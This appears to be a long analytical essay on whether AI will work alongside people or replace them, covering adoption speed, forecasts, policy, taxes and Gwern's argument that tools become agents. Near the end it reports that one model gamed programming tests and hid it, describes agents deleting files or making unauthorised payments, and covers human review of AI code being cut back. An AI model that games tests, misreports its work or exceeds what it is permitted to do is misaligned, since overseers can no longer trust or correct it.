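Even while the period lasts, some workers may gain and others lose. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 per cent. Gans replies that lawyers in this position might have less legal work to do. As with the aircraft inspections, they would all keep their jobs only if demand grew as much as output per lawyer, in this case tenfold.

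Which tasks AI automates also matters. Gans draws on research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert part of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it, and wages may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the hardest part instead, wages may fall while employment rises, as probably happened with taxi drivers. Automation can therefore raise the value of human work in an occupation by one measure and lower it by another.

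### How slowly organisations change

Even if an AI agent could do a whole job, employers would still have to adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products that use them, and both of these from adopting the products. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a major advance in a laboratory may take years to reach an insurance office. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation of the economy to take decades.

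Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and people spend a growing share of their working time controlling it. This counts as partnership only if people do more than approve whatever the AI proposes. Narayanan and Kapoor present this world as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and do not try to predict what comes after it.

The argument has held up through a year and a half of rapid progress partly because it never depended on AI staying weak. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery took four years and trials eight, instant discovery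 would shorten the wait by only a third.

Kapoor and colleagues don't want every delay to last, though. They ask how to speed up drug trials, for instance with computer simulations, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In some trades, following their advice would shorten the period of partnership between people and AI.

Slow adoption also helps workers less than the mechanism in the O-ring model does. A hospital that takes ten years to approve an autonomous agent may take nearly as long to approve an assistant. Its staff keep their jobs in the meantime, but AI does not make their work more valuable.

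Gwern, whose case for agents came up earlier, accepts that adoption is slow but argues that a crisis can speed it up abruptly. According to the *'tech economics' directory* on Gwern's website, existing companies are so used to building everything around people that they have to rethink their processes before they can take advantage of new technology, so unused potential builds up in the meantime. New companies have no old processes to rethink. If start-ups designed around agents can take customers from established firms, the time those firms need to reorganise no longer limits the whole industry.

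AI companies are an early test of how quickly organisations adapt to AI, because they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. In November the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI is probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and both organisations are very unsure how to interpret what METR saw. Still, a doubling inside one of the companies that use AI most is hard to reconcile with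 the idea that all organisations adapt slowly, though most of them may.

People remain necessary even in AI research. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

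### Forecasts of how long it will last

Mechanize, the company that wants to automate the whole economy, also expects people and AI to work together for a while. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, its founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that the models of the time only assisted engineers, who had to supervise them very closely. They pointed out that compilers already write nearly all machine code, and that simpler programming tools did not stop the number of software engineers from growing over 25 years. As AI writes more of the code, they expect engineers to spend more time deciding what to build, planning, testing and coordinating with other teams. Some may later move into management, until AI can do that too.

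Mechanize's dispute with Acemoglu and colleagues is therefore mainly about timing. Erdil and colleagues attribute the missing abilities to a lack of data. In their view, developers lack realistic settings for training agents and ways to grade whether an agent's code will be easy to maintain or whether the agent has understood a customer's vague request. Mechanize's immediate business is removing that obstacle, so the company has an interest in describing it as removable. Even so, its founders think software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and among the last that it finishes automating. AI will soon be able to do many of a software engineer's tasks, but doing all of them requires a system that can replace a person in almost any job done at a computer.

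The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the shortest timeline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They also think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. Most of their simpler projections, which extend recent trends in research ability, automation and productivity, put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028.

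These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although the forecasters want companies to do so. They also depend heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group infers that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent in the group's most aggressive model. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously and to expect the forecast to change again.

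*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gave a median estimate of three years until AGI, or early 2029. It reported that the length of task AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Faisal reported the same rate in November, a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

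People could keep working in partnership with AI long after it becomes capable of doing their jobs. AI that could do all white-collar work might exist in 2028, while most offices might take until the 2040s to reorganise around it. In that case, the AI Futures Project would have been right about capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption. The two groups disagree about open-ended work, where Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best researchers within about a year. Further tests of research judgment should help settle this disagreement.

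People could also keep some of the work for a very long time without earning more from it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which automated tasks produce data that help to automate further tasks. Where this eventually leads to full automation, the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly, following a power law in time. If the share were proportional to one over the number of years since automation began, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, and then take until year 40 to halve again. But when the model also lets capital accumulate, wages stagnate in the long run even as economic growth becomes explosive.

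## The case that markets will supply too little partnership without policy

Even if AI could raise the value of human work for decades, developers might not build that kind of AI. In a February 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI that makes human expertise more valuable is technically feasible. They think it would often benefit firms too, partly because a tool that only assists can be useful without being flawless. But they think much of the effort in AI goes into automating tasks and pursuing AGI, and they want governments to change that.

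### Which technologies raise the value of expertise

Expertise earns a high wage only if it is scarce and people will pay for what it makes possible. American crossing guards protect children's lives and typically earn around $40,000 a year. Air traffic controllers, who do something similar for aircraft, earn about $145,000, mainly because training one takes years rather than days. A technology can therefore hurt workers by making their expertise either unnecessary or common.

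Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories, which they illustrate mostly with electricians:

| Technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at their existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: makes existing machines better | A faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Little change |
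| Automating: gives a worker's task to a machine | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A fingertip sensor that lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | May rise or fall |
| Task-creating: requires people to do something new | Fibre-optic networks, which specialists must plan and maintain | Rises | Rises |

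The three economists call only the last category, technologies that create new tasks, unambiguously pro-worker, because a technology such as a new kind of network creates demand for knowledge that hardly anybody has yet. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940. They think new tasks are the main reason that two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero.

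But new tasks don't necessarily help the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation in the United States mostly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. New jobs may also need little expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery, and automation now threatens many of these too.

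Joshua Gans, who helped develop the O-ring model of automation, thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. The definition requires a technology to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But Gans points out that when more people can do something, that skill becomes less scarce and normally pays less.

Suppose 100 senior technicians earn $100,000 each and 100 juniors earn $50,000 each, for a total of $15 million. An AI tool then lets the juniors do senior work, and everyone gets the same pay. If that pay is $80,000, the total rises to $16 million. If it is $70,000, the total falls to $14 million, even though every junior earns $20,000 more than before. Whether the tool is good for workers depends on how far the price of the work falls and which workers are meant.

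Gans adds that education does the same thing. Literate people once earned a premium, which shrank when schools taught everybody to read and write, yet nobody concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers. As a teacher, he regards the spread of expertise as an obvious benefit.

The economists' paper supports a fairly good reply to this paradox. It classes expertise-levelling as ambiguous, not harmful, and notes that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" can mean different things, so schooling can be well worth having even though it leaves some educated people worse off. The paradox is also weaker for new tasks, which at first have no experts whose pay can fall. But this reply leaves the pro-worker category very narrow. Many assistive tools help novices more than experts, so a society could choose partnership at every opportunity and still reduce what its most skilled workers earn.

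### Three tools for one hangar

Acemoglu and colleagues' aircraft example includes a third tool besides the Automator, which directs a worker's every step, and the Assistant, which advises a trained technician.

The Automator would lower technicians' pay even if robots never arrived and airlines hired more people, because airlines would stop paying $79,000 for skills they no longer needed. But it would help people without certificates, who could take a job that might pay better than their current one, and pilots and cabin crew, who would spend less time on the ground.

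The Assistant lets technicians deal with rarer and more complex faults and, like a flight simulator, generates cases for them to practice on. But it also lets novices do work that used to require long experience, so experienced technicians may face more competition.

The third tool, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft. They practise on simulated vehicles and then get advice from the software as they work on real ones. Almost nobody does this job yet, so the tool creates no losers. The economists admit that this is unusual, and that a later version could bring the first spacecraft technicians new competitors. Liftoff's benefits also depend on growing demand for spaceflight, because the same software in a shrinking trade would train people for jobs that were disappearing.

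Two products show that the employer's aims may matter more than the software's design. Empowerment Companion, developed by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, helps cleaners with their work. It turns work orders into prompts, recommends a product for a stubborn grease stain and uses computer vision to check the result. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use much the same technology, and say that the difference "is intention rather than technology". They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Companion as Amazon uses Flex. Companion already checks the cleaners' work, so an employer might only have to start using the results to discipline them.

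This uncertainty supports another of Gans's objections, that nobody can predict the effects of technologies well enough to decide which technologies to promote. His example is a classroom assistant that the economists are helping to develop. It would work out what each pupil finds difficult and suggest groups and lesson plans to the teacher. They hope it will make teachers more effective and say that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers". Gans hopes so too, but notes that the tool might instead allow more people to teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. A government that subsidised it as pro-worker AI would therefore be guessing about its effect on teachers.

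The objection is strongest against subsidies for particular products and weaker against rules about how employers use them. A regulator can limit intrusive monitoring, as Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, without forecasting how any product will affect wages.

### Why firms might automate too much

Some firms already build tools that help workers, without government prompting. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers has reportedly halved the time its engineers need to write maintenance reports. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. These couriers had received more bad reviews than others with similar experience, but they did better than the others after the chatbot was added.

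Nobody knows how much pro-worker AI a well-functioning market would produce. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist and call their own evidence anecdotal. In the Hamilton Project version of their paper, they write that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version says only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment". They also consider a simpler explanation, that firms expect AGI to make such tools obsolete. If those firms are right, spending little on the tools is good business. The economists doubt that AGI is close, so they look for failures in the incentives of those who buy and build AI.

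A firm may buy a machine to reduce its workers' pay even when the machine is less efficient than they are. Suppose an employee could earn $200 a day elsewhere but gets $300, because the firm's most profitable product depends on what they know. Economists call the extra $100 a rent. If a machine can do the work for $250 a day, the firm saves $50 by buying it, but the employee loses $100. Together they are $50 worse off, because the machine costs $50 more than the employee's time is worth elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive, since every task they automate makes them less dependent on its members.

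Developers respond to what their customers want, but their history limits what they can easily sell. The leading AI companies have become good at making automation software and marketing it to large firms. A tool that made workers more important to their employers might compete with their main products. Start-ups that build on these companies' models, or hope to be bought by one of them, have reason to follow the same course. This is an example of path dependence, in which past investment makes one direction more profitable than another, even if a fresh start would favour the alternative. Workers can reinforce it if they resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

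The economists also blame an ideology. They argue that AI researchers have treated building machines that outthink people as their highest goal since the field began, and that this affects what firms and funding agencies fund. But if this goal leads developers to neglect profitable products, somebody who doesn't share the goal can make money by selling them. The start-up Humans& is trying to do this. An ideology can keep developers from making such products for years, but probably not forever unless something else, such as the incumbents' market power, shields them from competition.

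Few of these failures are externalities in the strict sense, meaning harms or benefits that reach outsiders other than through prices and wages, as pollution does. The employee's lost rent does not count because it is a loss of pay, and the waste in that example occurs because the $300 wage was more than the employee's time was worth elsewhere. A mistaken ideology does not count either. Path dependence involves an externality only where one developer's research makes similar research cheaper for others, who don't pay for that benefit.

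The clearest externality is the damage that job losses do to communities. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that link concentrated job losses to early deaths, family breakdown and substance abuse, but they discuss these harms separately from their list of market failures. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes these harms central to its argument and adds an externality in training. A firm that teaches its staff to work with AI may lose them to a competitor, so it trains fewer people than would benefit the economy as a whole.

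### What workers lose when they can be replaced

"The Turing Trap", an essay by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, is the best-known earlier argument that markets favour automation too much. Its title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person. The essay focuses more on power than the 2026 paper does.

The argument uses the theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that no contract can foresee everything. When something unforeseen happens, whoever controls something the business can't do without can ask for more. Suppose only one engineer understands an airport's baggage system. That engineer can demand better pay, and the airport will probably listen to their opinion on how to run it. If software learns what the engineer knows, the software's owner gains that influence. According to Brynjolfsson, knowledge in people's heads has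 helped spread economic and political power widely, because no single person could hold enough of it to run even a medium-sized business. Digital knowledge, however, is easy to own, transfer and concentrate.

A fully automated economy could still provide everyone with a generous income. But if the owners of the machines later decided to pay less, the recipients would have no work to withhold, and Brynjolfsson expects those owners to gain political power along with their wealth. He calls this a trap because people without power would have no way to improve their position. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists recommended that the winners compensate the losers, but once the winners had become powerful, they did not do so.

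People in a democracy would still have votes, and Andrew Hall argues that they may use them against AI companies. Votes might secure the income even after strikes had stopped working. Still, workers have a reason to prefer partnership to an equally large payment from the state, because partnership preserves their bargaining power. Each firm that automates reduces the bargaining power of workers in general by a small amount, and no single employer takes that harm into account.

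Brynjolfsson blames three groups for excessive automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and easier to cut costs than to find new markets. Policymakers tax labour more heavily than capital.

He thinks all three overlook the larger gain. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and bloodletting, but still lived far worse than people do now. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This is a good argument against merely copying what people already do, but a weaker one against AI that can invent new products and make them, because the thought experiment assumes that people do the inventing.

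### Nine policies and the failures they might fix

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for policy. They do not pair each one with a particular failure, but most of them can be matched to a problem:

| Policy | Problem it could address |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to shape the AI those sectors buy | Buyers who care only about cutting costs |
| Build AI expertise in government | Agencies that can't judge what they are buying |
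| Fund research on AI that works well with people | Research whose benefits go partly to other firms |
| Award public money through competitive prizes | Subsidies that protect weak projects |
| Tax labour, equipment and software more evenly | A tax code that favours machines |
| Enforce antitrust law | Path dependence around a few dominant companies |
| Give workers a say in how AI is developed and used | Automation or surveillance aimed at workers' pay and autonomy |
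| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid use as training data | Firms that take knowledge without paying for it |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Professions that keep out newcomers equipped with AI |

Gans complains that none of these policies has an obvious link to a cause of the undersupply. He thinks economists should first identify what the market prices wrongly, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels, and only then choose a remedy. Otherwise they end up listing policies they would want anyway. He is right about government expertise and prizes, which would be equally sensible if markets supplied exactly the right amount of pro-worker AI. Looser licensing is also hard to justify as a remedy, because it spreads expertise-levelling tools, which the paper itself calls ambiguous. As Gans says, a doctor would not think it pro-worker. But his complaint is too broad, because antitrust,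 tax reform and paying people for the knowledge that AI learns from them do correspond to causes that the paper names.

Health care and education are probably where a government could do the most without new taxes. Government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92 per cent of spending on schools. Public buyers this large can influence a technology quickly. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that did not, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade.

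### Does the tax code favour machines?

The tax argument is the best quantified. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) summarises research by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 28.5 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. The gap has since widened. According to the OECD, taxes in 2025 took 30.0 per cent of the cost of employing a single American worker on the average wage: 15.4 points in income tax, 7.1 in the worker's social security contributions and 7.5 in the employer's.

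Taxes on equipment and software fell that year, when Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost at once. Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives these rates for corporations:

| Investment | Before the 2025 act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
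| Training specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

A negative rate is a subsidy. The rates on investment are not directly comparable with the 30 per cent rate on labour, because they are shares of the return, while the labour rate is a share of everything the employer pays. If a $100,000 machine earns $8,000 a year after wear and tear, a 3.3 per cent tax takes about $264 of that $8,000.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) denies that the tax code favours machines over workers. Firms have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, and the 2025 act extended this treatment to equipment. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, $100,000 spent on either wages or a machine now saves $21,000 in tax that year. Employers also pay payroll tax on wages, but economists generally think workers bear it through lower pay. If so, the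 tax does not make workers more expensive to employ than machines.

The dispute depends largely on whether workers accept less take-home pay because of tax. Suppose someone will do a task only if they take home $70, and a machine can do it for $85. Without taxes, the firm would hire the person. If tax takes 30 per cent of what the firm spends on labour, hiring them costs $100, so the firm buys the machine, and the economy uses $85 of resources to replace $70 worth of effort. But if the person would accept $55, hiring them costs about $79, and they get the job. The bias towards machines is therefore likely to be greatest where pay can't fall, such as under a minimum wage, and small where workers have few alternatives.

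Even if the tax code does favour automation, that may not explain much of the automation that has occurred. In the published version of their study, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to an optimal one would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. That is a lot of jobs but a modest change in how income is divided. The 2025 tax cuts look large in the table, but the Congressional Research Service expects them to raise business investment by only about 1.4 per cent. The table also shows the same tax rate for firm-specific training as for software, which makes it harder to argue that the tax code discourages firms from investing in their own staff.

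Some proposals go beyond removing a bias. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed ending full deductions for equipment and adding excise taxes on automating technology. Michel quotes Simon Johnson, one of the three economists behind the pro-worker paper, calling a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. But assistants and autonomous agents use the same chips, so such a tax would make both more expensive. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

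Any fixed tax on AI also faces Gans's problem of prediction. In *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) use an economic model to show that a tax designed for AI that replaces labour does great damage if AI complements labour instead, and vice versa. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. Of the policies they compare, only this one leaves society better off in both cases. It does not require officials to know in advance which tools will help workers. Brynjolfsson likewise prefers broad incentives to mandates for particular technologies.

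Under this rule, the government would tax automation even when something else, such as an oil shock, caused real wages to fall. The rule might also subsidise the machines that replace translators or junior programmers, because average wages can rise while those workers lose their livelihoods.

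## The case that autonomous AI will win

A tax or subsidy might make assistive tools more profitable than autonomous agents for a while. But if the advantage of autonomy grows as AI improves, one that is large enough today will be too small in a few years. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect that advantage to grow: agents earn more because they don't have to wait for people, and they become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

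### Waiting for the person

The first reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person takes a day to do a job. AI then takes over most of it and works *a* times as fast, while a share *h* stays with the person, who works at the old speed. The person's part still takes *h* of a day and the AI's part takes (1 − *h*)/*a*, so the whole job gets faster by a factor of

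$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/a}$$

As *a* grows, *S* approaches 1/*h*. A person who keeps a tenth of the work therefore limits the speed-up to ten, however good the AI becomes. If AI does the person's share too, at the same speed, the speed-up is simply *a*. Removing the person then makes the job faster by a further factor of *a*/*S*, which works out at 1 + *h*(*a* − 1). With *h* at 10 per cent:

| Speed of AI compared with a person | Speed-up with the person | Speed-up without | Gain from removing the person |
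|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 100 | 10.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 1,000 | 100.9 times |

At first, the firm might keep the person and hardly notice the delay. By the last row, the person accounts for almost all the time the job takes.

Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where programs compete to trade within microseconds. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, a faster program can never cut the delay by more than half. Traders therefore keep people out of these decisions, and lose money when something goes wrong. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour because of faulty software, before its staff could work out what was happening.

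A large enough advantage in speed can make up for worse work. In the second row of the table, the autonomous system would still deliver ten good results for every 9.2 from the partnership even if nine out of ten of its results were useless. This assumes that useless results do no harm and take no effort to spot, which is roughly true of failed attempts at a mathematical proof but not of failed surgery.

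Gwern also argues that people want outcomes, and that advice is a poor substitute. Karnofsky had used Google Maps as the model of a good tool. Gwern replies that drivers really want to be at their destination without having to drive, not to be given directions. YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation. Its lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. That was by YouTube's measure, though, and viewers might have chosen a different one.

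The formula caps the speed of one job and the output of one worker, but a firm can hire more workers. Extra speed may also be worth little. A client who needs a contract by Friday gains nothing if it arrives on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Even then, the firm still has to pay the person. If a job used to cost $100 and the person's tenth of it still costs $10, a rival without that person can eventually charge much less than $10.

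*h* can also change. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the human share as the effort a person spends specifying what they want, checking the result, correcting mistakes and dividing up the work. In one simulation, the AI can't predict what the person wants in 30 per cent of decisions. Making the AI more accurate and letting it correct most of its own mistakes cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice as much effort. In this model, human effort stops growing with the task only if the person has nothing left to specify, check, correct or divide up. Liang regards this all-or-nothing result as the prediction most likely to be wrong, since an agent that learned during a task might need less and less guidance.

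Liang's model also suggests a reply to Gwern. No matter how capable an agent is, someone has to tell it what they want, and for unfamiliar work that can take a lot of explanation. But this protects the person whose wishes matter, who may be the firm's owner. An owner who can explain the goal directly to an agent has less need for the employees who used to work out the details.

### When code outran its reviewers

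Software development is a real-world test of whether a human step becomes the bottleneck. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that the company had roughly reached its target after ten months.

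The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company did not solve this by getting people to review faster. It sent much of the work around them:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
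| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

This is what we would expect from Gwern's argument. Once AI had made code quick to write, the human step delayed the rest, and the company reduced that step. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so managers saw no obvious reason to restore it. But He and colleagues point out that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that the reversal rate is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case because its staff could spend without limit on AI tools.

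Even so, people looked at two-thirds of the changes. A firm can gain a great deal by shrinking the human share without eliminating it. Cutting *h* from 10 to 5 per cent, for example, raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to twentyfold. Gwern's argument may therefore predict a long decline in human involvement better than a sudden end to it.

Public software projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the typical rate was 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.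 However, among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

Some developers think human code review should end. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person must remain accountable at every step.

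### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that even someone who wants only good advice should get it from an agent, because the ability to act makes a system better at learning. This argument is less familiar than the first and, if correct, more damaging to the case for tools.

Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the part survived. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs about 2,000 of them, on average, to narrow the threshold to one degree. A system that chooses its own tests needs ten, because it can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Real experiments are noisier, but a well-chosen test can still be worth many random ones.

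Gwern finds such choices at every level of machine learning. A model can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute before answering and which examples to study. If it has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it should choose more cats. Software can also choose the settings and design of the next model, and a system can act in the world and learn from what happens. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that no human game contained. Programs that had only studied human games could fail badly against strategies so poor that no person had tried them.

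Gwern concedes that all this is harder to build and can take much more computation, but expects the advantage to grow as tasks get harder.

The best systems will probably learn by acting, as Gwern argues, but it does not follow that customers must let them act. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself, yet a Go player could use it purely as an adviser. Every modern chatbot has a mechanism that lets it concentrate on part of its input, and whether that counts as an action does not affect anyone's job. Gwern uses "agency" for both how a system learns and what its owner lets it do, but for partnership, an assistive tool only has to leave the decision to a person.

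When learning requires action in the real world, the intelligence argument becomes a version of the speed argument. A system that runs its own laboratory can start its next experiment at once, while one that must wait for a scientist's approval learns at the scientist's pace. This argument is probably strongest in research.

### Is an agent at least as good as a tool?

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose to only give advice. It will therefore match the tool where acting doesn't help and do better where it does. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act, and that the benefits of experimenting last long enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

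As a statement about ability, this is hard to dispute. But a buyer also has to consider what the agent's mistakes will cost, who will watch it and who will be liable. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a job at 100 times human speed, so that with a reviewer it completes 9.2 jobs a day and without one it completes 100. Each job earns $10, a serious mistake costs $100,000, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of serious mistakes. Before wages, the firm makes:

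| Serious mistakes by the AI | With a reviewer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 jobs | $55 a day | −$1,000 a day |
| 1 in 50,000 jobs | $88 a day | $800 a day |

In the first row, the agent loses money on the average job, and its speed increases the loss because it does a hundred jobs a day. So a system with more abilities can be worth much less to its owner. But the agent has the advantage once it makes fewer than about one serious mistake in 11,000 jobs, which is only a little over twice as reliable as in the first row. The cost of mistakes is therefore a serious objection to Gwern's proof at any given moment, but it is weak in the long run except where a single failure would be catastrophic.

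Liability affects the calculation because the firm counts only the losses it has to pay for. If customers bear most of the $100,000 loss, the agent looks profitable to the firm much sooner.

The proof also assumes that an agent will remain an adviser when its owner wants it to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI, gives reasons to doubt this. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by supplying the expected answers instead of writing code that worked in general, and users reported that it hid what it had done. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but its training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. An owner therefore has to pay for monitoring and restrictions that a simple route-finder doesn't need.

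Human oversight is an expensive and unreliable answer to this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that delete files or make unauthorised payments, sometimes through a long series of steps that the user can't follow. Checking the final output may not reveal what went wrong, and developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance. Users tire of constant requests for permission, and they lose the skills they need to spot mistakes because they no longer do the work themselves.

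These findings count against both sides, because they show that agents cost more than Gwern's proof allows and that human reviewers are less useful. If the reviewer in the example caught only 20 per cent of the mistakes, the firm in the first row would lose $55 a day even with a reviewer, and would do better to use AI only for advice or not at all. Mitchell and colleagues think better design could help, for instance by making users stop and think at important points and by rotating overseers before they tire. Such measures slow the work down, which brings back the drawback described in Gwern's first argument.

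### A thousand robots for a thousand rooms

Gwern's economic argument is about the speed of a process, and the founders of Mechanize make a related argument about the number of workers. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that AI will augment people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, but they expect it to replace them in the long run. They give the example of cleaning a room, where a person can use a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, or a humanoid robot can do the whole job. The first method needs a person in every room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand humanoid robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, with no workers.

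The number of workers grows slowly, so an economy of assisted workers can grow quickly only if each worker keeps getting more productive. An economy of robots can also grow by building more robots. If 100 cleaners with good tools can clean 2,000 rooms a day, they would need tools that made each of them ten times more productive to clean 20,000. A firm whose robots clean 2,000 rooms a day would only need ten times as many robots.

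Cheap robots would also limit wages. If a robot costs $4 an hour to run and cleans as fast as a person, no firm that cares only about clean rooms will pay a cleaner more than $4. People could still find work at a low enough wage, but they might not be able to live on it.

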